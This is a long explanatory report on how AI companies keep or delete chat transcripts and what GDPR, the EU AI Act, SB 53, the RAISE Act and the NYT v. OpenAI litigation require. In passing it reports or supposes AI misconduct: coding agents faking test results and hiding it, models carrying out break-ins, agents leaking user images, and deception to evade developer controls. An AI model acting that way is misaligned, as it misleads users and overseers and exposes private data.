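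Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for (purpose limitation), and it may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires (storage limitation). If the company collected a chat to answer a question, it fulfilled that purpose within seconds. However, the GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, and it lets a company store data for longer if it will use the data only for research. These exceptions apply to alignment research only if it counts as scientific research.

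**Article 6** requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. For this sample, the realistic choices are consent and "legitimate interests", which a company can rely on only if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

Article 9 adds stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. To use this data, the company needs a specific exception as well as legitimate interests, such as explicit consent or a national law that permits the research. The brother's depression is health data, and he may not know that the conversation took place. The company could filter such chats out, but it would lose many of the personal conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for harm.

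**Article 17** gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when they withdraw consent or the company no longer needs the data. A company normally has one month to act on a request, which may be why many companies delete chats within 30 days. It can refuse if erasure would make research impossible or seriously impair it, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards from anyone who uses the research provisions. Researchers should work with anonymous data if they can, and otherwise replace names with codes. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so a company may keep it indefinitely. But a chat without a name can still mention someone's job, town and illness, which could together identify them. Anthropic's clause on indefinite retention covers "de-identified" as well as anonymised data, but the company would still have to follow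 the GDPR for European users' chats that could identify someone.

### Does alignment research count as research?

The GDPR contains no definition of scientific research. The EU's national privacy regulators, who sit together on the European Data Protection Board, published a draft interpretation in April 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) lists six factors:

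- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- qualified researchers who work independently
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

The regulators presume that a project with all six is scientific research. If any are missing, the company has to justify the label.

One of the regulators' examples is close to alignment research. An AI start-up studies bias in generative models with a university, a board of independent experts reviews the ethics, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The regulators accept this as scientific research even though the start-up may profit from the results. They would probably accept a study of deceptive or reckless behavior too if a company set it up the same way.

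Under the draft, a company can also store data before it has a complete research plan, as long as it names an area of research and explains how it expects to use the data. "Rare failures of deployed AI agents" seems specific enough. The company can often give research significant weight when balancing its legitimate interests against users' rights.

However, much of what AI companies do with transcripts looks more like product maintenance than research. An engineer who finds a fault, fixes it and tells nobody outside the company has produced nothing others can check. Independence is also a problem, because the regulators expect researchers to be free to publish, and an employer may want to suppress an embarrassing result. The regulators' example of work that does not qualify is a retailer analysing its own customers for marketing.

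The regulators also rule out storage for "generic scientific research purposes". This seriously hinders retrospective search, because the best reason to keep a broad archive is that nobody knows yet which behavior will matter. A company would also struggle to show that it needs every conversation when a 1% sample is enough for the more common failures.

On this reading, the two-year sample could probably qualify if the company defined its research area, arranged an outside ethics review, restricted access and published what it found. The company would still need an Article 9 exception for the sensitive chats. An archive of every conversation, kept in case it proves useful, probably would not qualify. Courts may disagree with the regulators, and the guidelines are still a consultation draft.

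If the woman in Spain later asked the company to erase her chat, it would usually have to comply, because the regulators think erasing one person's data will rarely harm a study of a very large number of people. They are more willing to accept a refusal when a study depends on a few people's data or is still tracking a trend over time. A company that had found only three cases of a dangerous failure might therefore be able to keep all three. But the company can't tell which transcripts it will need until someone finds a failure, and by then it will have deleted some of them on request.

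The EU may soon change this test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) points out that this would be the first such definition in the operative text of any EU law. The proposed definition requires research to meet ethical standards and allows a commercial aim, but does not mention independence or publication, so AI companies would probably find it easier to meet than the regulators' six factors.

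The member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The privacy group noyb objects that their version would create massive loopholes for AI. In late November, Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* was still proposing amendments to the research definition ahead of negotiations with the European Parliament, so the existing GDPR continues to apply.

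### Controllers and processors

For consumer chats, the AI company usually decides why and how to use the data, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. For business traffic, the deployer is usually the controller, and the AI company is a "processor" that may handle the data only on the deployer's instructions.

If the AI company decided to search the insurance firm's Claude Code sessions for signs of misalignment, it would be using the data for its own purpose. According to the European Data Protection Board, a processor that does this breaches the GDPR and takes on a controller's responsibilities for that use. This is true even if the study might be valuable and the AI company already stores the transcripts.

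The insurer can permit the study, and how it does so determines the AI company's role. If the insurer commissions the study and decides its purpose, the AI company remains a processor, like a firm hired to run part of a drug trial. If the insurer hands over transcripts for the AI company's own research, the AI company becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis. If the two plan the study together, they are joint controllers and need a written agreement on who is responsible for what.

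The insurer may have little reason to agree, since it would take on legal work and some risk to its clients' privacy for research that mostly benefits others. An AI company can ask for permission in its standard contract, but permission to scan for misuse does not automatically cover research on the model's mistakes.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains the EU's most direct rules on keeping AI records, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection,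 provides otherwise.

The event logs that the Act requires may not have to include transcripts. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other systems, a provider might argue that times, tool names and error codes are enough. This argument seems weak for agents, because an investigator can rarely trace a dangerous action without seeing the command. Technical standards could settle what these logs must contain, but they were not ready in 2026.

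The missing standards were the main reason for delaying the rules. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI safety components in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep supplying the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. So in December 2026, nobody had to keep logs under Articles 12, 19 or 26(6).

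Most chatbots and coding agents will stay outside these rules even after 2027, because the high-risk category depends on what a system is for. An agent that repairs software or answers questions about recipes is not high-risk. If an employer turned the same model into a tool for ranking job applicants, that tool could be high-risk, and the employer might take on the provider's duties.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. They generally have 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and major disruption to infrastructure. A provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes before telling the authorities. The article's start date is less clear than that of the logging duties because it is in a different chapter, but it can have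 little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track, document and report serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. But the duty begins when someone notices an incident, and Article 55 does not require companies to store ordinary transcripts to help them find one.

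### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to include a transcript.

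The law defines such incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins by Anthropic's models injured nobody, and the company found no sign that the models tried to hide what they did, so it probably did not have to report them under this law. SB 53 has one rule on keeping records, which requires a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it to keep the unredacted information for five years.

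New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also required developers to keep test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Those records would have been unusually useful for alignment research, although they covered tests and not customer traffic. Amendments agreed with the governor later replaced much of the original text with wording close to California's.

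| Rule | Who must act | What the law requires | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Event logs, kept for at least six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports of serious incidents | Little or no practical effect yet |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Documentation and reports of serious incidents | Yes |
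| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Incident reports; unredacted safety documents for five years | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Incident reports within 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |

None of these laws expressly requires a company to keep full transcripts of ordinary use. A company that deletes all its chats after 30 days can comply with every one of them.

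### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A lawsuit can affect stored transcripts much more than any of these laws. Under US law, a company involved in a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence even if it would normally delete it, a duty known as a legal hold. It may also have to give that evidence to the other side, a process called discovery.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models that could reproduce them. In January 2025, the Times and other news organisations told the court that OpenAI was deleting ChatGPT conversations that might be evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI resisted a "carte blanche" demand, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

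The news organisations renewed their request, and on 13 May 2025 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve this data without an order, and that the volume of deleted chats appeared significant based on the news organisations' figures.

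The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. Wang refused on 16 May. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that at a hearing later that month she tried to reassure users that their data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

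OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, calling the order unprecedented and arguing that no evidence justified it (objection in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025). Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

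The two sides later agreed to end the ongoing duty as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved this on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). For about four and a half months, OpenAI had been unable to fully honour its promise to delete chats within 30 days. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue saving the output of certain accounts. The European exception may reflect the GDPR, under which an American court order is not in itself a legal basis for keeping data.

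OpenAI's alignment researchers could not freely search the logs kept under this legal hold for examples of a rare failure. Wang required OpenAI to keep the logs separate, and the company said that only a small legal and security team could open them.

In a second dispute, the news organisations wanted to read a sample of 20 million chats, which OpenAI had drawn at random from those dated December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business, education and API customers. The chats all predate the preservation order, so OpenAI had them only because it had kept them under its ordinary practices.

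OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. It argued that the rest were irrelevant and that disclosure would invade users' privacy. The news organisations considered other chats relevant because they could help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with or substitute for copyrighted works. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

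Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests. As the National Law Review explains, he thought three things protected those interests well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying information, and a court order restricting how the parties handle the evidence. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily submitted their chats to OpenAI.

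The news organisations' lawyers thus gained access to a sample about 13 times as large as the one Sharma and colleagues studied. A sample of that size would have an 86% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If a company built such a sample for alignment research, opponents in a lawsuit might demand it. De-identification would reduce the harm to users, but would not stop opponents from demanding the sample.

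Deletion also carries legal risks. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main copyright question was also unresolved in early November.

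### A hospital's deleted file

Suppose a hospital in Munich uses an agent to tidy its document store. On 10 December 2026, the agent mistakes a patient's surgical report for a duplicate and deletes it. The staff notice the loss on 14 December. The hospital stores full transcripts itself, and it buys the model directly from an AI company that keeps API traffic for 30 days.

| Record | Holder | How long must the holder keep it? |
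|---|---|---|
| Surgical report | Hospital | Ten years after treatment ends, under the German Civil Code |
| Account of the data loss and the response | Hospital | The GDPR requires one but sets no period |
| Agent's transcript | Hospital | No fixed period |
| Copy of the API traffic | AI company | No required period; normally deleted by 9 January 2027 |

The loss of the report is a personal data breach under the GDPR. The hospital must notify the privacy regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the loss is unlikely to put the patient at risk. It must document the breach either way. It also needs to recover the report. If there is no backup, the transcript may contain the only remaining copy, because the agent probably read the file before deleting it. The hospital has a strong reason to look there, because if it fails to keep a patient's record, a German court will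 presume that it did not carry out the essential treatment steps missing from that record.

The AI Act adds no requirements here, because tidying documents is not a high-risk use. If the agent ranked emergency patients by urgency, the Act would class it as high-risk, but the six-month rule for keeping its logs would not apply until December 2027.

The hospital can justify keeping the transcript while it investigates or expects a claim. If the patient learns of the loss in December 2026, the usual time limit for a claim expires at the end of 2029. The hospital should ask the AI company before 9 January to preserve its copy, which may include reasoning that the hospital never received. As a processor, the AI company has to help with the breach, but its standard contract may not make it easy to extend the retention period.

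The hospital's staff may study the transcript to find out what went wrong, and Germany's Health Data Use Act allows hospitals to reuse treatment data for quality assurance and patient safety. The AI company may diagnose the fault if the hospital asks it to. It may add the transcript to its own alignment research only if the hospital agrees and the law permits using the patient's health data. German law allows research with such data without the patient's consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's, but medical confidentiality also applies. An outside researcher would face the same limits.

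The simplest solution may be to replace the patient's details with invented ones before sharing the transcript. If nobody could identify the patient from the result, the GDPR would no longer restrict it. But the edit might remove whatever in the original report caused the mistake, such as a line marking it as a copy. The hospital could first have the AI company run the agent on both versions to check that the edited one still leads to the deletion.

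## What do users agree to, and how does refusal change the evidence?

A company may have the legal right to study a conversation but be unable to because the user switched off a setting or deleted the chat. People have good reasons for doing this, but they don't do it at random, so the remaining conversations can give a misleading picture of how often a model fails.

### Settings, temporary chats, thumbs and deletion

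On personal ChatGPT accounts, including Plus, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default and allows OpenAI to train models on the user's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning it off doesn't delete saved chats. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for the extra context it takes from a user's coding environment. In sessions under Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, OpenAI may use content to improve its models whatever the user has chosen.

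He could ask in a temporary chat instead, which OpenAI doesn't use to improve its models. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that if he saves the chat to show his doctor, it becomes an ordinary chat under his usual setting.

The equivalent setting for Google's Gemini is "Keep Activity". If a user turns it off, Google stops using future chats to improve its AI models, but its reviewers may still read some of those chats to protect users and the public. Google can also turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services, whatever the user's settings.

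Deletion is the strongest control, although companies make exceptions for some chats that they have already reviewed, flagged or de-identified.

Giving feedback can override a user's refusal to share data. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files. Few people would guess that feedback on one chat could also send Google unrelated, private ones.

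### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. The exceptions were conversations that users had sent as feedback or that its systems had flagged for safety review, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*. This default set the company apart from its competitors, as heise online's *Opt-out required* notes.

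On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would ask all Free, Pro and Max users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button, and a small training switch that was already on. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* argues that this design encouraged people to agree without thinking.

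Users could put off the decision until 8 October, a deadline Anthropic had moved from 28 September, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, so an old conversation stayed out of training unless the user went back to it.

Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training on their conversations. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company said it wanted these conversations mainly to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless chats, and to help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer period would support model development and safety improvements, but did not explain why that required five years rather than two.

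Anthropic keeps saved chats until users delete them, whichever setting they choose. The setting mainly determines whether Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy for training, so the two options differed less than "30 days or five years" suggests.

The Decoder also argues that the design was unlawful in Europe because a pre-ticked box is not valid consent under the GDPR. That objection is strong if Anthropic relies on consent. However, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the revised policy also claims a "legitimate interest" in making sure AI benefits society. That legal basis doesn't require the user's agreement.

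Anthropic at least showed existing users a screen and required an answer, whereas OpenAI had trained on chats by default from the start. But clicking "Accept" with the switch already on is poor evidence that a user wanted to share their conversations.

### Does "improve the model" let a researcher read the chat?

Training a model on a conversation and reading it are different uses. In training, software adjusts the model's weights using millions of texts, and no one has to read any of them. An alignment researcher may want to spend an hour on one conversation to find out why the model lied in it. A user could reasonably accept either use and object to the other.

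Anthropic's policy permits research in broad terms. According to ConductAtlas, the version in force since July 2026 says Anthropic uses personal data, among other purposes, to improve its services, conduct research and study topics "such as the societal impacts of AI". The opt-out mentions only training and improving models. Read literally, the policy might let Anthropic study the chats of people who have refused training.

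The company's advice to users seems narrower. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* promises people who allow training that Anthropic will separate their data from their user ID before any review, and that only a small number of staff "involved in model training" will have access. An alignment researcher trying to correct a model's behavior probably fits that description, but it is less clear that someone writing a paper about deception does.

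Anthropic's rule for flagged conversations explicitly allows it to use them for AI safety research, even if the user has opted out. These conversations are mostly flagged for suspected misuse, so the clearest permission covers few of the conversations that alignment researchers most need.

OpenAI says staff or contractors may read a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve model performance unless the user has opted out. Alignment research would usually have to count as improving performance, so staff could not read an opted-out chat just to study a rare failure. OpenAI's European privacy policy also lists research as a purpose and gives developing new features as an example. A user who read that would be unlikely to expect their chats to be used to study whether ChatGPT manipulates people.

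Google comes closest to describing the work itself in what it tells users about its human reviewers.

The phrase "improve the model" can plausibly cover an employee reading a chat to diagnose a fault, but users may not have understood this when they agreed. A separate sentence in the settings, such as "our staff may read your conversations to study how our models fail", would remove most of the doubt.

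### What a 2025 survey found, and what has changed

After Anthropic's switch, all six companies in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* trained on consumer chats by default. The Stanford study covers 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot. The companies generally did not train on business customers' chats by default.

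The team expected most people to keep the default and doubted that these users understood what they were agreeing to. It criticised the name "Improve the model for everyone" for making refusal seem selfish. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training on them.

Some of this is out of date. Microsoft does not train foundation models on chats from the Copilot app it released in August 2026. Anthropic now tells users that it filters or obscures sensitive data. Meta has added Incognito Chat, although TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that questions remain about how to verify its privacy.

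Most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026).

### How refusal changes the failure rate

Suppose 60% of users share their conversations, and the model deceives the user in one of every 100,000 of them. The other users tend to discuss more sensitive matters, and the model deceives them three times as often. If the service handles 100 million conversations a month and users in both groups average the same number each, the shared conversations contain 600 cases of deception and the unshared ones contain 1,200.

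The true rate is 1.8 per 100,000, but the company measures 1 per 100,000, an underestimate of 44%. Two-thirds of the failures are in conversations its researchers can't study.

More generally, if a share q of conversations is available and failures are k times as common in the rest, the available data understate the overall rate by:

**1 − 1/(q + (1 − q)k)**

| Share of conversations available | Failures twice as common in the rest | Three times | Ten times |
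|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 17% | 47% |
| 60% | 29% | 44% | 78% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 88% |

*How far the available conversations understate the overall failure rate.*

Collecting more shared conversations won't fix this. Even a sample of 60 million would only give a very precise estimate of the failure rate among shared conversations. The rule of three has the same limitation, because finding no failures in shared conversations doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be in the others.

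Refusal can also make failures look more common than they are. People who refuse may be more technically skilled and catch the model's mistakes early. If failures were half as common among them, the shared conversations would overstate the overall failure rate by 25%.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Suppose a newspaper reports a leak and a sixth of the people who share their chats stop doing so. If the model had failed those people twice as often as it failed the average sharer before the leak, the measured failure rate would fall by 20% even if the model stayed the same. A company that released a new version that month might mistakenly credit that version with the drop.

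A company can correct part of the bias if it knows what kinds of conversation are missing. Say health questions make up 5% of shared chats but 20% of the rest, and the model fails in 20 of every million health chats and two of every million others. The failure rate in the shared chats is 2.9 per million, while the true overall rate is about 4. The company could calculate the correct figure from the proportion of health chats in each group, but to learn those proportions it would have to run software over conversations whose owners had refused training. The correction would also fail if people with the most serious health problems were the least willing to share.

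### Which conversations are missing?

Health questions are one example, since the companies discourage people from sharing them freely. Anthropic recommends care with medical records, bank details, passwords and confidential documents. OpenAI and Google tell users not to enter sensitive or confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A user who follows this advice may leave out a diagnosis or use a temporary chat, so researchers will see fewer cases in which the model gave dangerous medical advice or false reassurance.

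Conversations during a personal crisis may be missing for similar reasons. Someone who asks about suicide at night may delete the chat the next morning. Sharma and colleagues found that potential for harm was concentrated in personal subjects, so these gaps probably matter most for studying failures such as encouraging a delusion or pushing someone towards a decision they regret.

Confidential work is missing because AI companies exclude most business accounts from training by default. The conversations may still exist on Anthropic's servers, but its researchers can't study them without the customer's permission. Business agents can change databases, send messages and spend money, so failures such as faking a test result or exceeding a permission may be more common in business use than in consumer chats. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues left out business traffic and opted-out consumers,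 so it can't show how failure rates differ for those groups.

People delete chats on every subject, and some delete a conversation because it went wrong. A user who realises that the model encouraged a false belief might be too embarrassed to keep the transcript.

Conversations in Meta's Incognito Chat are missing too. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward warned that such private chats could make harmful answers harder to investigate, according to The AI Track's *WhatsApp Adds Incognito Chat for Private Meta AI Conversations*.

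### Why complaints miss deception

Feedback fills a few of these gaps, because people who have refused to let their chats be used for training sometimes choose to report a bad answer. It works well for failures that users can see, such as a crashed program or a rude reply, but badly when the AI deceives the user.

A hypothetical coding model fails 10,000 times a month. Half the failures are crashes in the programs it writes, which every user notices, and half are faked test results, which only 5% of users notice. If 2% of the people who notice a failure click thumbs-down, the company receives 100 complaints about crashes and five about faked tests, although the two problems are equally common.

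Suppose the next version hides its faked tests better, and only 1% of users notice. The company would receive one complaint a month instead of five, and could easily mistake the drop for better behavior.

Some deceived users click thumbs-up, so a reviewer looking for deception should check some highly rated and some unrated conversations as well as the complaints.

### The case against keeping conversations

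People who turn off these settings have sound reasons to distrust privacy promises. In 2025 OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared by link, and removed the feature only after a public backlash. The Stanford team found that Amazon's Nova chatbot also made shared chats available to search engines, though without users' names. According to Proton, a company that sells privacy software, Meta AI showed people's prompts on a public "Discover" feed in June 2025, sometimes with usernames and photos that made the users easy to trace.

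In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had posted images from ChatGPT users online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, there were 53 images, and OpenAI declined to say whether they were AI-generated or identified real people. The leak is especially awkward for alignment research because companies increasingly use models to search transcripts, and a model that reads private conversations can also expose them.

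These reports are good evidence that companies make mistakes with private conversations, although none describes a leak from an archive kept for alignment research, and the 2025 cases came from features for sharing or displaying chats. A thief would get about 60 times as much from five years of chats as from one month's.

Removing a user's name doesn't fully protect their privacy. According to the Stanford team, contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material they received. Conversations also reveal more than the bare facts in a form. For example, someone might explain that they caught HIV by injecting drugs, not just that they have it.

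The settings also give no choice to the people users talk about. Only the woman in Spain, not the depressed brother she asked about, can opt her account out of training. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's July policy makes users responsible for having the right to share what they enter. That puts the duty on the sister, who is worried and probably hasn't read the policy, and does little to protect her brother.

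Retention can also do harm without a leak. If people fear that a company will store their questions, some will leave out an important symptom and get worse advice, and others won't ask at all. Researchers then lose those conversations, so storing transcripts to find failures could drive away the people most exposed to them. It is uncertain how large this effect is among chatbot users. A company could measure it by showing randomly chosen users a clearer notice about storage and counting how many sensitive questions they ask afterwards.

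Together these points make a strong case against keeping every conversation for years by default. The case is weaker against keeping a small sample that few people read, but even a small sample carries risks for people who gain little from the research.

### What would make a research sample fairer?

Short retention periods limit how much a thief can take. Keeping all transcripts for 30 days and a random 1% for two years, as suggested earlier, would preserve most of that benefit.

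Restricting who can read the sample reduces casual snooping. OpenAI limits access to staff and contractors who need it for their work, and says it monitors and logs every access to user content. These logs help only if somebody checks them, and users can't see them. A company could publish how many conversations its staff opened each year and why. None of this protects users if the rules change, and Anthropic's policy allows the company to pass on personal data in a merger or bankruptcy.

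Separate consent for safety research seems fairest, because someone who doesn't want to help build a commercial product might still agree to let researchers look for dangerous behavior. Companies already ask separately about other uses, such as with OpenAI's setting for Codex environments, so adding another setting would not be technically difficult.

Leaving the switch off by default is less intrusive, but fewer people may agree, which could make the evidence worse. If only 10% turned it on, and failures were three times as common among the rest, the sample would understate the overall failure rate by 64%.

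A company can reduce this problem by asking randomly chosen users for permission to read a single conversation and counting the refusals. Suppose it asks 10,000 people, 7,000 agree, and 70 of their conversations contain a failure. The failure rate among those who agreed is 1%. If the company assumes nothing about the 3,000 who refused, the rate across all 10,000 could be from 0.7% to 30.7%. If it can justify assuming that failures are at most three times as common among those who refused as among those who agreed, the upper limit falls to 1.6%.

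## Can failures be found when the AI company does not hold the transcripts?

A business can refuse to let an AI company store its prompts and outputs, as well as refuse to let it train on them. Under this arrangement, called zero data retention, the company's researchers have no transcripts to sample. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on whether to offer their most capable models with zero data retention. Each then designed a system in which the customer keeps the transcripts and the AI company's software scans them.

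### What zero data retention promises

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Its staff can't review the content, and it doesn't train on it unless the customer opts in. Customers need OpenAI's approval for this arrangement and become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

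OpenAI still holds some data, but too briefly to help an investigator. It may keep a model's encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours on the machine that made them, to avoid processing the same text twice. If a customer runs a long job in the background, OpenAI stores the answer on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect it.

Besides its exceptions for suspected child abuse images and severe risks, OpenAI has an arrangement called Private Retention. This lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention for a particular model after giving a customer written notice, and store the customer's content in encrypted logs that no person is allowed to read unless the law requires it.

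### The dispute over the 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as a standard option for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The new rule required 30 days of storage. It did not affect consumers or businesses on ordinary terms, because Anthropic already stored their data. Organisations with zero data retention had to turn on storage for the workspaces where they wanted the new models, but could keep zero data retention everywhere else.

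Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Suppose a thief steals the logins of four bank employees and sends 300 requests over two weeks, each of which looks like routine IT work. A classifier that checks each request and keeps no record of it will probably find nothing, while one that can compare all 300 might detect the attack. This is a good argument for storing data for some time, but not for 30 days in particular.

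Anthropic limited and recorded its staff's access to customer data. It also let eligible customers use their own encryption keys and see a log of when staff had opened their data.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally understood the security argument, but many in regulated industries still found it difficult to use a model that required their data to be stored. A bank that lets another company hold sensitive data has to notify its own clients and change its contracts. Many businesses also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety, and an Anthropic reviewer may not have the clearance that their own staff have.

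On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. But OpenAI accepted Anthropic's premise that some serious risks become visible only over several interactions, so they disagreed mostly about who should hold the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the AI company to hold the alert.

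Anthropic moved towards the same position on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Claude Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this option at any time.

So Anthropic is temporarily not storing those customers' data, though it had called such storage necessary. It may consider these customers low-risk because it knows who they are. That is only partly reassuring, because one of the threats it describes is the theft of a trusted customer's credentials.

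Both systems were at an early stage in December 2026. OpenAI had planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its API documentation now lists Private Safety Processing as an option for customers with zero data retention and refers them to a white paper and a setup guide. When Anthropic updated its list of covered models for the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it still described its system as rolling out in phases from the autumn. Customers have to request access, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that a request doesn't guarantee it. Neither company says how many customers use its system.

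### From a stored session to an alert

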